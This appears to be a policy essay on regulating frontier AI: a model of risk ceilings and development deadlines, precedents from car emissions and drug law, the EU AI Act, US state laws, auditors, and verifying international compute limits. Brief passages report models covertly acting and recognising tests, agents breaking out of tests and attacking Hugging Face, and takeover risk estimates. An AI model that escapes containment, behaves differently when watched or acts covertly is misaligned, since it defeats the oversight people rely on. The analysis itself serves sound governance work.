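The AI Futures Project illustrates how a risk threshold might work with numbers chosen "for the sake of example". At full speed, AI goes from automating software engineering to outperforming top experts at nearly everything in 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance of an irreversible AI takeover. A good risk threshold lowers that chance to about 40 per cent, which averages roughly 1 per cent a month for each of three frontier companies.

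However, a monthly limit on risk does not limit the total risk. If three companies each run a 1 per cent risk of catastrophe a month for 18 months, the total chance of catastrophe is about 42 per cent. If they go more slowly and take 30 months at the same monthly risk, it rises to about 60 per cent. Going slowly lowers the total risk only if the monthly risk falls enough to make up for the extra months.

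### A ceiling on risk and a deadline

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, turns these numbers into a model. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University and not the Gans of the adoption model, asks whether a government can keep two promises at once: that the monthly danger never exceeds a ceiling, and that no stage of development arrives more than a year late, since a longer delay might let a rival take the lead. The paper is a preprint. Gan used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra and to write the simulation code, then checked the output.

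The model describes danger as a hazard, written λ, which is the rate at which catastrophe arrives if it hasn't happened yet. A hazard of 0.05 a month means a chance of about 5 per cent that month. The hazard at any moment is

λ = [h(F) + k(F) × dF/dt] × e^(−S)

Here F is capability, which runs from 0 when AI automates software engineering to 1 when it outperforms top experts. h(F) is the monthly danger of operating a model with that capability. k(F) is the danger of each step to a stronger model, and dF/dt is how fast the developer takes those steps. S is the stock of safety knowledge, which reduces both dangers in the same proportion. Adding 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2, to S halves the hazard.

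If a developer slows down and learns nothing, it still takes the same steps, so the total danger from steps doesn't change. But it spends more months operating each AI system, so the danger from operation rises. In this model, a slowdown lowers the total risk only if safety researchers use the time well or the developer gets through the more dangerous stages faster afterwards.

Whether the two promises are compatible comes down to a short calculation.

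1. Without any safety knowledge, operating the final model carries a hazard of 2.82 a month, which would bring a catastrophe within about 11 days on average. The ceiling is 0.0492, so the hazard is about 57 times too high.
2. Safety research has to halve the hazard about 5.8 times, because 2 to the power of 5.8 is about 57.
3. If the developer spends all its compute on safety research, each halving takes 2.9 months. The halvings therefore take 17.2 months in total, before rounding.
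4. Development takes 18 months at full speed, and the deadline allows another 12, so the developer has 30 months.
5. If safety research is less productive than assumed, the 17.2 months grow in proportion. They still fit into 30 months as long as productivity is at least 17.2/30, or 0.57, of the assumed value.

Below 0.57, no rule lets the government keep both promises, because no order of pausing and developing can produce the knowledge in time. The government might still fail above 0.57, because the calculation assumes the developer uses every chip on safety for all 30 months, which leaves none for building the models.

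The result also depends on the developer's lead over its rival. If the lead were seven months instead of twelve, the developer would have 25 months, and the minimum productivity would rise to 0.69. ChinaTalk estimates that American companies lead by close to seven months, although the AI Futures Project thinks China would need about a year to catch up if American development halted, because China would have less to copy.

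### Learn, then replay

Gan also constructs a plan that keeps both promises if productivity is at least 0.69 of the assumed value. The developer first spends a year using all its compute for safety research, without building a stronger system. It then follows its original development path, with every stage exactly one year later.

The plan works because compute keeps growing during the year of learning. In the model, compute doubles every six months, so the developer has four times as much after a year. Following the original path would have taken half of the developer's compute at the start of the year, but takes an eighth at the end. The other seven eighths can go to safety research while development continues.

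At a productivity of 0.69, the year of learning provides about two fifths of the knowledge that the final model needs, and research during the replay provides the rest. The plan's chance of catastrophe is then 8 per cent, compared with 75 per cent at full speed. This comparison understates the gap, because the 75 per cent assumes the higher, fitted productivity, at which the plan's risk is 2 per cent.

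Customers get no service for 30 months, and over five years they lose 13 per cent of the value they would have received. The loss looks modest because services grow so fast that most of their value comes after the 30 months.

If the government can rule out any productivity of safety research below the fitted value, a version with smaller losses for customers is enough. The developer learns for 7.5 months, then gives 21 per cent of its compute to development, 40 per cent to safety and 39 per cent to customers. Customers lose about 4 per cent of the five-year value, though still about half of the value over the first two years. The risk is 8 per cent. Better evidence about safety research would therefore greatly reduce customers' losses, even if the research itself stayed the same.

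The weakest assumption in this plan is probably that compute grows whatever the developer does. A company that earned nothing from customers for two and a half years would struggle to keep doubling its compute every six months, and without that growth the replay would take up a much larger share of the company's compute. A government could pay for the compute, or investors might wait, but the model includes neither possibility. Gan acknowledges that the model takes compute growth as given.

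The plan also depends on early lessons applying to later models. Research on a model that has just automated software engineering has to protect people from one that outperforms every expert. OpenAI found Astra harder to monitor than Sol, which is some reason to doubt that lessons carry over so well.

### Whether to learn early or late

If early lessons fade, the developer might do better to build further before pausing. This is close to Bostrom's advice to build quickly and pause just before launch. Gan compares starting dates for a 12-month pause that shifts compute from capability research to safety.

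If safety research is equally productive throughout and all its lessons last, pausing at the start is best and cuts the risk from 75 to 15 per cent. The best date moves to the tenth month only if stronger models make the research three times as productive and half of what people learn early becomes useless. Even then, waiting until the tenth month leaves a 27 per cent risk, compared with 30 per cent for pausing at once.

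So the timing of the pause matters much less in this comparison than whether anyone pauses. But starting too late can make the pause less effective. In the scenario, three quarters of the danger at full speed comes in the last three months. By then the current model is already dangerous to operate, and little development remains that new knowledge could make safer.

A late pause also can't undo an earlier breach of the ceiling. At the ceiling of 0.0492, no starting date works when lessons fade and research improves. A pause at the beginning would have to last 35.5 months to give enough protection, but the deadline allows only 12. If the government tripled the ceiling to 0.15, only pauses starting between about 13.5 and 15.8 months would work. Earlier pauses would produce too little learning, and later ones would start after the developer had already exceeded the ceiling.

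### If safety research achieves little

If safety research is weak, a risk ceiling delays development. In Gan's simulation of one version of the ceiling, development is 25 months late when research has half the fitted productivity and 52 months late when it has a quarter. Either delay breaks the promise to stay ahead of a rival. Under fixed compute shares, development arrives on the same dates whatever the research achieves, so weak research increases the danger instead.

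Some of the rules can do harm if safety research achieves nothing. In the scenario, the compute floors would then raise the chance of catastrophe by about 5 percentage points, and a lag on research models by about 17, because companies would spend more months operating dangerous models.

A year's pause at the beginning lowers it by about 5 points even then. The developer collects more chips during the pause and then passes through the dangerous stages faster. This result would reassure few people who fear a sudden rush after a pause, since it depends on assuming that a step is no more dangerous when a developer takes it faster.

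Gan also tries the rules on ten versions of the safety technology, adjusting each rule to use a year of the lead wherever it causes delay. The compute floors and a pause with safety research both lower the risk in all ten versions, the floors by 15 to 71 points and the pause by 21 to 68. The results for the simulated ceiling range from a fall of 74 points to a rise of 24. If nobody knows how productive safety research will be, moving compute into it early therefore seems safer than slowing down late. A better-designed ceiling might do better than the simulated one, which slows the developer just enough to stay under the limit.

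### Which conclusions survive other inputs

Gan states that the inputs are judgements. The 18 months, the 75 per cent and the 40 per cent all come from an example that the AI Futures Project invented to illustrate its proposal. The fitted productivity comes from the same example and is the value at which a 12-month pause, with compute held constant, would cut the risk from 75 to 40 per cent. A minimum of 0.57 therefore means 57 per cent of a guessed value. The comparison with a pause is a further assumption of the model.

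Gan sets the ceiling at the level where the simulated rule uses exactly a year of lead at the fitted productivity, so it isn't an independent standard of safety either. It comes to about 1.6 per cent a month for each of three companies.

The table shows how the minimum productivity changes with other inputs. Each figure is relative to the fitted value in its own version of the model.

| Version | Minimum for any rule | Minimum for learn, then replay |
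|---|---|---|
| Original scenario | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| Development takes 36 months at full speed | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| Safety research becomes three times as productive | 0.22 | 0.64 |
| Half of early knowledge becomes useless | 0.49 | 1.07 |
| Full-speed risk is 5, 10 or 25 per cent, with a lower ceiling to match | 0.57 | 0.69 |

Losing half of the early knowledge damages the plan most, because research productivity would then have to exceed its fitted value. Slower development lowers the minimum productivity required, but customers would have no service for four of the first five years and would lose 43 per cent of the five-year value instead of 13 per cent.

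The last row covers a range of opinion about the danger. Surveys of AI researchers report median estimates of 5 to 10 per cent for extremely bad outcomes, and one forecasting group put the chance of an AI takeover by 2100 at 25 per cent. The minimums stay the same only because the ceiling falls along with the risk. If the full-speed risk were 10 per cent and the government kept the original ceiling, the final model's hazard would be only about four times too high, and by the same arithmetic the minimum for any rule would fall from 0.57 to about 0.21. A government with a fixed ceiling therefore has a much easier task if the lower estimates of risk are right.

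Some conclusions don't depend on these numbers. If the final model would exceed the ceiling without safety research, and research might turn out to be useless, no rule can guarantee both the ceiling and a deadline. A government needs some evidence that the research works before it can honestly promise both. For any inputs in this model, holding capability research to a smaller, constant share of compute increases the danger if nobody learns anything. Fixed compute shares always give fixed dates, provided companies can't get round them by buying more chips.

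The model does not cover whether companies would obey or how a rival would react, though Gan discusses agreements between states in a separate paper. It also assumes that outside assessors can measure the hazard, but no existing test lets them do so. A threshold would need quantitative estimates of risk, and the AI Futures Project notes that METR's existing risk report contains none.

Nobody has measured the productivity of safety research in these terms either. Researchers can measure how much a method reduces bad behaviour in tests, but that is a different quantity. For example, OpenAI and Apollo trained o3 against covert actions and cut their rate in tests by about five halvings, which at face value is most of the 5.8 that the scenario requires. But the model often recognised the tests, and covert actions in a test may have little to do with the chance of losing control of a much stronger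 model. Researchers could get a more useful measurement by applying a safety method to one generation of models, predicting how well it will work on the next, and checking the prediction in situations that the new model does not recognise as tests.

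## Laws that require checks which do not yet exist

A government could pass a law that caps the monthly risk from frontier AI even if no one can yet measure that risk, and count on developers to find a way to comply by a set date. Governments have regulated other industries this way, sometimes successfully.

Lee, Hounshell and Veloso (2007), in *Innovation and Technology Policy*, discuss this approach, which is usually called technology-forcing regulation. The regulator sets a deadline for meeting a standard that firms can't meet with existing means, so they have to develop something new. The rule may specify only the result or also the method. Either kind can fail if the regulator misjudges the technology or the industry's ability to innovate, because firms may then spend heavily on something that doesn't work.

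### The catalytic converter

In 1970 the US Congress amended the Clean Air Act to require a 90 per cent cut in carbon monoxide and unburnt fuel from new cars by 1975, and a similar cut in nitrogen oxides by 1976. No car then on sale came close to meeting these limits. Lee Iacocca, then a senior executive at Ford, said the changes could do "irreparable damage to the American economy".

The technology was nearer than the carmakers suggested. A catalytic converter turns pollutants in hot exhaust into harmless gases, and in 1957 the industry's own researchers had called it the most promising approach. Dexter (1979), in *Case Study of the Innovation Process*, describes California's first request for exhaust controls. In March 1964 the carmakers told the state that they could not fit any before the 1967 models. In June the state certified four devices, three of them converters from independent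 firms. By August the carmakers had found that they could supply their own controls for the 1966 models.

The same argument arose over the federal limits. Engelhard, a catalyst maker, said it had run a converter for 25,000 miles and later for the full 50,000 that the law required. Ford objected that Engelhard had used fuel and oil that drivers could not buy. In 1972 William Ruckelshaus, head of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), refused to delay the limits, but a court made him reconsider, and in April 1973 the agency gave the industry an extra year. It set interim limits strict enough to push carmakers towards converters, and most new cars had one by the 1975 model year. According to Vinsel's *Establishing the State of the Art*, the EPA assessed the technology and held a series of hearings to decide whether to grant such delays. The hearings gave the agency evidence from suppliers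 as well as from the companies that wanted more time.

Cutting nitrogen oxides required a better converter, which worked only if a sensor and a small computer kept the mixture of air and fuel almost constant. Early in 1975 a General Motors vice-president called it "a theoretical possibility". In June 1976 California announced that a Volvo fitted with one had met all three of the original limits and emitted less than half the permitted nitrogen oxides.

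Even so, the industry met the standards late and not in full. The limits on unburnt fuel and carbon monoxide took effect in 1980 and 1981, and Congress weakened the limit on nitrogen oxides from 0.4 to 1.0 grams per mile. Lee, Veloso and Hounshell (2007), in *Linking Induced Technological Change, Competitiveness and Environmental Regulation*, use patents to argue that the rules caused innovation. Patenting in emission control rose in the 1970s and 1990s, when limits were tightening, and fell in the 1980s. Patenting in car safety followed a similar pattern, though, so part of the rise may reflect broader changes in the industry.

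Airbags are a useful comparison because the same companies faced a similar demand at the same time. In 1970 regulators ordered carmakers to protect front-seat passengers automatically by July 1973. General Motors sold about 10,000 cars with airbags and gave up, and airbags became common only from the late 1980s, when customers were willing to pay for them. Lee, Hounshell and Veloso attribute one explanation to David Gerard and Lester Lave. In this account, carmakers had more reason to believe the EPA because it depended on Congress for long delays, while the safety agency could postpone its own deadline. Lee, Hounshell and Veloso think this neglects how hard it was to develop a complete airbag system with suppliers.

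### Proof that drugs work

The American drug safety law of 1938 called for "adequate tests" of safety without naming any, and it did not require companies to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that their drugs worked. In *FDA and Clinical Drug Trials*, the historian Suzanne White Junod quotes an FDA lawyer's recollection of what companies sent in. A doctor would receive free samples, try them on eight patients and write back that "they all got along fine".

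Senator Estes Kefauver began hearings on the drug industry in 1958, and experts told him how poor most of its research was. His bill made little progress until people learned that thalidomide, a sedative popular in Europe, caused severe birth defects. According to the FDA, both houses of Congress passed the bill unanimously on 2 October 1962, and President Kennedy signed it eight days later. The law required companies to show that a drug worked, with "substantial evidence" from "adequate and well-controlled" studies.

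The default changed too. Under the 1938 law, a company could sell a new drug after 60 days unless the FDA intervened. After 1962, it had to wait for the agency to approve the drug. Amodei's proposed waiting period of 60 to 90 days for new AI models is closer to the 1938 rule, because the wait ends unless an agency extends it.

Congress did not define a well-controlled study, but medical researchers already knew how to run one. In 1948 the British statistician Austin Bradford Hill published a trial of the antibiotic streptomycin that assigned tuberculosis patients to treatment at random, partly because there was not enough of the drug for everyone. Many researchers had still not adopted such methods, and one expert estimated in 1951 that 45 per cent of clinical trials had no control group. The FDA wrote its own definition only in 1970, when it was trying to remove ineffective drugs from sale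 and drug companies were demanding hearings.

The 1962 law also required the FDA to review again the more than 3,400 drugs it had approved on safety alone since 1938. FDA's *Drug Efficacy Study Implementation (DESI)* lists a final decision from May 2026, and a few cases remain open, including one on amphetamines. Companies may keep selling the drugs in the meantime.

Critics think the law did more harm than good. *Theory Evidence and Examples of FDA Harm (2020)* argues that the FDA does harm on balance, and relies partly on a 1973 study by the economist Sam Peltzman. He estimated that the 1962 law had cut the number of new drugs by more than half. Some of the missing drugs would have been useless, and his estimate doesn't separate those from the ones that would have saved lives. But the longer wait for better evidence did harm patients who needed the good drugs, as we would expect from Bostrom's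 argument about delay.

### What AI shares with cars and drugs

Engineers could measure exhaust before Congress limited it. California had set up a standard driving test for emissions in the 1960s, so everybody knew what a car had to do to pass, even though no car could do it yet. Drug companies could copy Hill's trial. Congress forced carmakers to invent a device and drug companies to use an existing method, but it did not have to force anyone to invent the measurement.

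Many proposed AI rules require measurements that nobody can yet make. A law requiring developers to keep the chance of catastrophe below 1 per cent a month would be like a law against dirty exhaust in a country where nobody could detect carbon monoxide. Developers would still submit something, as drug companies did between 1938 and 1962, but the regulator would have trouble identifying what was wrong with it.

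Even a good test can fail if the product detects it. From 2009, Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected the official emissions test and reduced pollution only during it. Researchers discovered the excess pollution by measuring cars on the road. AI models that detect tests pose a similar problem for regulators, although their developers did not intend this.

Engelhard was well informed and stood to make money if the limits survived, so it also challenged carmakers' claims about what was impossible. Its officials told the EPA that Chrysler had dropped the company as a supplier to punish it for speaking up, which Chrysler denied. Few firms would profit in the same way from showing that a stricter AI safety standard is achievable. Organisations that test models have the expertise, but they depend on developers for access. Computer security is probably the exception, because many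 companies sell protection against theft and would gladly tell a regulator that developers could do better.

Finally, Americans could tolerate slow progress on cars and drugs. The air stayed dirty for several more years, and people kept buying medicines that may not have worked. A government can tolerate similar delays over hiring software that treats some applicants unfairly, even though people are harmed. But a deadline that may slip by six years does not protect against an irreversible catastrophe unless development stops in the meantime, and a law requiring such a pause is much harder to pass.

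### The EU AI Act and its missing standards

The European Union has gone furthest in requiring checks on AI before those checks are ready. Its AI Act places the heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, such as software that sorts job applicants, marks exams or decides who gets essential services, and AI components in products such as medical devices. Suppliers must manage risks, keep records, make human oversight possible and achieve suitable levels of accuracy and robustness. They must also show that they comply, in some cases to an outside body.

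The Act leaves most of the technical detail to harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write. A company that follows one can presume it complies with the matching part of the law. Legislators set August 2026 as the start date for most duties on high-risk AI systems, but by autumn 2025 it was clear that the standards would not be ready in time.

Some of the delay came from the timetable. The European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021 but did not formally request the standards until May 2023. It asked for them by April 2025, although legislators were still changing the text the standards had to match until early 2024. Standards committees work by consensus, and many members are volunteers with other jobs. The subject was also unfamiliar. A standard for a kettle can specify how hot the handle may get, but engineers have no agreed limit for how much worse recruitment software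 may perform for one group of applicants than another.

In November 2025 the Commission proposed amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to the law firm CMS, duties on stand-alone high-risk systems would have begun six months after the Commission confirmed that standards and other guidance were available, and duties on AI in products twelve months after. The latest possible start dates were 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively. CADE's *EU’s Digital Omnibus proposes major delay to AI Act high-risk rules* noted that the Commission could also have used this mechanism to start the rules early. The article warned that the old deadline might arrive before legislators had agreed to change it.

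The Council, which represents EU governments, completed the adoption of the changes on 29 June 2026. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) confirmed on 29 July that they were in force, four days before the original deadline. Under the final text, the duties begin on those two dates whether or not the standards are ready. This delays them by 16 months for stand-alone systems and by a year for AI in products.

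Fixed dates are probably the better choice. Companies subject to the rules also send experts to the committees that write the standards, so a trigger would have given them a reason to work slowly, at least until the final dates. But the EU may have to postpone the duties again if the standards are still missing in late 2027, and each postponement would make the next deadline less believable.

### Too early, or too late to start?

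One reading of the delay is that Europe legislated too early. Legislators promised people accurate, robust and fair AI before engineers could say what those words required, and companies then spent years preparing for rules that nobody could explain. If legislators had waited for the standards, they could have written duties that worked from the first day.

The other reading is that the law came at a reasonable time but the supporting work started too late. The Commission could have paid for full-time work on the standards in 2021, as California had set up its driving test before it limited emissions. Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes* reports that the Council blamed delays in setting up national authorities and arrangements for assessing companies, as well as late standards. The delays in setting these up fit the second reading much better, because a government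 doesn't need a scientific discovery to appoint a regulator.

Committees could have written standards for record-keeping and documentation years ago, and starting sooner would have helped. For fairness and robustness, an earlier start might only have led committees to disagree sooner. Without a law to prepare for, probably no one would have funded the work either. The best order may therefore be to pass the law, pay for the standards at once, and set the deadline after seeing how the work goes.

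A survey gives some support to the view that the follow-up matters most. In *Governing rapid technological change*, Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025) questioned 29 European specialists in mid-2024. The specialists agreed that whether AI regulation stays useful will depend more on how governments implement and enforce it than on its scope or technical details. However, very few of them worked in industry, and they answered before the standards missed their deadline.

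### General-purpose models since August 2026

The EU did not postpone its rules on general-purpose models, although the checks on those models are at least as uncertain. Developers of the most capable models must evaluate them, reduce serious risks, secure them and report serious incidents. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Instead of waiting for harmonised standards, developers can follow a code of practice that independent experts drafted in under a year. The code leaves them to choose suitable methods and explain their choice, and the Office must then judge whether the methods were good enough.

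So far the AI Office has mostly requested information. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates the first formal requests to 29 August, while Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August. One set of requests asked leading developers about security, outside evaluations and how they monitor models after release. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published proper summaries of their training data. If the answers are inadequate, the Office can evaluate a model itself. Weak safety measures can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. A company with annual sales of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

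On 6 November the Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about the incidents in which their agents had broken out of tests. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, explained why in an interview reported in ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). The companies had filed the incident reports the Act requires, but the Commission still didn't know how many incidents there had been or which had affected Europe, and it had learned of some from the press. She also said that the companies themselves sometimes don't know what their agents are doing.

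Her last point limits what any reporting duty can achieve, because a developer can't report an attack it hasn't noticed. Still, the duty gave the Office a legal basis for its questions, and the answers may help it decide what monitoring to require. Virkkunen described information requests as the usual first step and said formal investigations could follow.

The Office also faces a dispute about whether the Act applies to these cases. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that some lawyers think it covers only models already on the market, whereas the attacks happened during tests. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* interpreted the Act more broadly. The official told reporters that the Commission will not apply the rules during testing, but that they become applicable if a model gets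 out and affects the EU market, as in the attack on Hugging Face.

If courts accept that interpretation, a developer could test a dangerous model with poor containment and break no EU rule until the model escaped. The rule would then work much like liability, applying once something had gone wrong. If courts reject the interpretation, the Act may not cover such escapes. Either way, legislators who worry about what happens inside AI companies would need to write a rule for testing and internal use.

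### What American states require

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, covers some of developers' internal use of their own AI models. Since January 2026, the largest developers have had to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, report critical safety incidents to the state, and send the state summaries of their assessments of the risks from internal use. The developers choose what the framework contains. An earlier draft of the bill would have required outside audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement.

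New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after legislators agreed to bring it closer to California's law. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident. The maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, much lower than in the bill that Salib defended.

Illinois's SB 315 goes further by requiring annual audits from 2028. The delay gives auditors some time to develop methods for judging safety as well as compliance, so the requirement is a mild form of technology forcing.

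Two California bills from 2025 cover those who certify or audit AI. As introduced, SB 813 would have let the state's attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI developers, and would have given certified developers some protection from lawsuits. AB 1405 would create a public register of AI auditors and set rules to keep them independent of their clients.

| Law or bill | When it applies | Check | Whether the check exists | Date |
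|---|---|---|---|---|
| US drug amendments | Before sale | Controlled trials showing that the drug works | Yes, though the FDA defined them only in 1970 | Signed October 1962 |
| US Clean Air Act | Before sale | Emissions in a driving test | Yes, though no car could pass at first | Limits for 1975 and 1976, later postponed |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Before sale or use | Assessment against the Act's requirements | Partly, because standards are late | December 2027 and August 2028 |
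| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Once on the EU market, with tests in dispute | Evaluations, risk reduction and incident reports | Partly, because evaluations can't rule out serious dangers | Duties from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | Before release and during internal use | Published framework and incident reports | Yes for whether companies comply, weak for whether models are safe | January 2026 |
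| New York RAISE Act | Mainly before and after release | Similar to California's | As in California | January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Every year | Audit | Yes for company conduct, weak for model safety | From 2028 |
| California SB 813, as introduced | When a developer seeks certification | Certificate from a private body | No agreed standard for granting one | Introduced 2025 |
| California AB 1405 | Before an auditor takes on work | Registration and independence rules | Yes | Introduced 2025 |

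American states have mostly avoided the EU's difficulty by requiring less. A company can publish a framework and report an incident without any new science, so these duties could start quickly. But a company can also meet them with a weak framework, as long as it follows that framework.

### Private verification bodies

In *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch*, Dean Ball wants private organisations to do much of the checking. Ball, who helped write the Trump administration's AI plan, generally prefers light regulation, but he thinks AI differs from earlier software. He wrote the article after Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from general release because of the model's hacking abilities.

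He rejects a licensing agency like the FDA because he doubts one agency could understand all the varied risks of a general-purpose technology, and because it would concentrate a lot of power that AI companies or their opponents could try to capture. He prefers national transparency rules, government tests for threats to national security, and a network of independent bodies that inspect the largest developers to check their claims about safeguards. He names METR, Apollo Research and the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute as early examples of such bodies.

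This plan has advantages. Private bodies can pay more than governments and change their methods without new legislation, and if one of them overlooks a danger, another may find it. Ball also asks them mainly to compare what a company claims with what it does, which is easier than proving that a model is safe.

American medicine tried something similar in 1905, when the American Medical Association (AMA) set up a council that charged drug companies a fee to evaluate their products. The AMA's journal accepted advertisements only for drugs with the council's seal. Junod credits the council with progress against misleading medicines, and the FDA later adopted many of the standards that reformers of the period had promoted. But the council couldn't afford clinical studies and had no authority to demand them. The AMA ended the seal programme in 1955, and its income from drug advertising then rose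 sharply.

People who doubt Ball's plan can therefore object that auditors lack both methods and independence. More money and legal powers would have helped the AMA's council with methods, because other researchers knew how to run a trial, but AI auditors still have to develop many of theirs. Until those methods improve, an auditor can honestly confirm that a developer ran the tests it promised, and the public may take this to mean that the model is safe. SB 813 would have made this misunderstanding more harmful, because the certificate would also have weakened the position of people who sued.

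Independence is easier to improve. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. In an experiment published in 2013, the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a common fund and had other people recheck some of their readings. Under the old system, auditors often reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was above it. Auditors under the new system reported much more accurately, and the factories they audited cut their pollution.

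Legislators could fairly easily copy the random assignment and the common fund for AI auditors, and AB 1405's register might be a start. The rechecking is harder to copy. In Gujarat, a second person could repeat a measurement by putting the same instrument in the same chimney, but no instrument can settle a disagreement between two auditors about whether a model would sabotage safety research. The state could at least recheck the factual parts of an audit, such as whether the company gave the auditor complete records.

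### The federal position at the end of 2026

Congress has not passed a law that sets safety duties for frontier models. The government set up voluntary testing of some of these models after President Trump issued an executive order in June 2026. Mondaq cited this testing as one reason binding federal rules remained unlikely. Voluntary testing is limited because developers can decline it. Britain's AI Security Institute had tested earlier major models before release, but Anthropic chose not to submit Claude Mythos 5.1.

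The accord that Trump and six technology companies signed in September is voluntary too. According to the Associated Press and Forbes, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. A company could probably do all three with existing methods, but no court can make it do so, and the signatories have not agreed on a test of what the auditor should find.

The administration has also tried to stop states from setting their own rules. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the House's moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. A president can't repeal a state law by order, so the laws stand unless a judge strikes them down or Congress overrides them (preemption). If Congress did this before 2028, no one would find out how well Illinois's audits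 work.

The midterm elections in November made such a law less likely unless it also contains federal duties. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast and wants stricter rules, puts the Democrats at 250 or more House seats and 56 Senate seats in the Congress that meets in January 2027. On his figures, an AI bill with every Democrat's support would need four Republican senators to get past a filibuster. To override a veto, it would need 11 Republican senators and up to 40 Republican representatives. He thinks getting past a filibuster is probably achievable, but overriding a veto would be very difficult at today's level of concern.

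Bills lapse when a Congress ends, so the sponsors of those from the old Congress will have to reintroduce them. One such bill is Sanders and Casar's proposal to ban superintelligence. Another, from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would require developers to put advanced systems through a Department of Energy testing programme before release or face fines of at least $1 million a day. The department would have to develop the tests, much as the FDA had to define a proper trial.

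Wiblin expects more from measures that already appeal to both parties, including protecting model weights from Chinese theft, protecting whistleblowers, reporting incidents to Congress and perhaps requiring a way to shut systems down. He also suggests questioning company staff under oath and adding money for federal AI testing to a bill that Trump can't easily veto, such as the annual defence budget. Most of these ideas need no new method for judging whether a model is safe, which may be part of their appeal, though the money for testing could help produce one.

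Wiblin considers it essential to slow the race while models are around the human level, and none of this would do so. He thinks Congress will slow it only after an event at least as shocking as the attack on Hugging Face, and he urges people to draft the legislation now. Kefauver's experience supports him, since the hearings had already exposed the poor state of drug research when thalidomide made a vote possible. The drafters of an emergency AI law would have less to work with. They could require secure weights and prompt incident reports at once, but they could not yet specify what evidence would prove that a model is safe. They would have to give an agency the power to define that evidence later, and they would have to decide what developers may do until then.

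## Verifying that rivals keep to a limit

A national law on frontier AI does not bind developers in other countries, so a government may put off its own limits until it can see that its rivals are holding back too.

Nuclear testing is a useful precedent. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where each could detect the others' explosions from a distance. They left out underground tests, partly because instruments had trouble distinguishing small ones from earthquakes and the governments could not agree on how many inspections to allow. Seismologists later got much better at telling the two apart, and in 1996 the United Nations adopted a treaty against all nuclear tests. That treaty has still not entered into force, so better detection can make a wider limit possible, but governments may still not accept it.

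In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) survey ways countries could check on each other. They assume that governments already want an agreement and that a state might spend billions of dollars to break it in secret. Even so, they think countries could probably verify many agreements, although most mechanisms need years of research first. Where the technology isn't ready, giving inspectors more access can often make up for it.

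### Declaring and counting chips

Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips that few companies can make, so chips are a good thing to count. Each country would declare which data centres house AI chips, how many each holds and who owns them, and would update this registry whenever a chip changed hands. Inspectors would then check that a random sample of the declared chips was there. If a site declared 10,000 chips and 500 were missing, a random check of 100 would have a better than 99 per cent chance of finding at least one missing.

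Scher and Thiergart think governments could set up a chip registry in under a year. It would disclose how much computing power each owner has and where it is located, which companies and armies may consider sensitive information. It would not disclose what the chips are being used for.

New AI chips are easier to register than old ones because fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced chips, and inspectors could follow each chip from the factory. Companies have already sold millions of AI chips that no central body has tracked.

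### Inspecting data centres

Between visits, cameras and guards at the perimeter could show that no chips leave a site. Countries have accepted similar monitoring under nuclear treaties, and inspectors could start with existing equipment. The obstacle is political, since a government would have to let foreign inspectors into some of its most valuable buildings. They would see the layout and staff but would not need to see any code.

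A camera can't show what the chips are calculating, so the operator could keep a log of every job, and inspectors could rerun a sample to check that the results match the log. Suppose a site has 10,000 chips, which provide 7.2 million chip-hours in 30 days, and a forbidden training run would need 2 million. If inspectors can confirm that 6 million chip-hours went to permitted work, the remaining 1.2 million are too few for the forbidden run. Inspectors would therefore not have to identify every job, but they would have to add up the unexplained hours across all of a country's sites.

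Whoever reruns a company's jobs can see its code and data. Scher and Thiergart therefore suggest a special data centre that both sides trust not to leak secrets, though they admit that this is a lot to ask.

### Measuring power and network use

An electricity meter shows roughly how hard a data centre is working without revealing its code. Scher and Thiergart doubt that power use alone can distinguish permitted jobs from forbidden ones if a state is trying to mislead the inspectors. Metering might work better if the operator gave inspectors temporary access to its code, so they could learn what each kind of job looks like on the meter.

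Limits on network connections look more promising. When many chips train a model together, they must repeatedly exchange updates to its weights. For a model with a trillion weights, one full update can take about two terabytes, whereas a thousand-word answer to a customer takes a few kilobytes. Inspectors could let a group of, say, 128 chips communicate quickly with each other but restrict the group's connection to everything else. That connection would be fast enough to send text to customers but too slow for the group to take part efficiently in a large training run.

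Scher and Thiergart think this would need only minor changes to existing equipment. Inspectors would need physical access but would not need to see any code, so they would learn very little about legitimate work. The limit would restrict that work, though, because services that send out a lot of data, such as video generation, might not fit within it. New training methods that need less communication would make the limit less effective.

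### Functions built into chips

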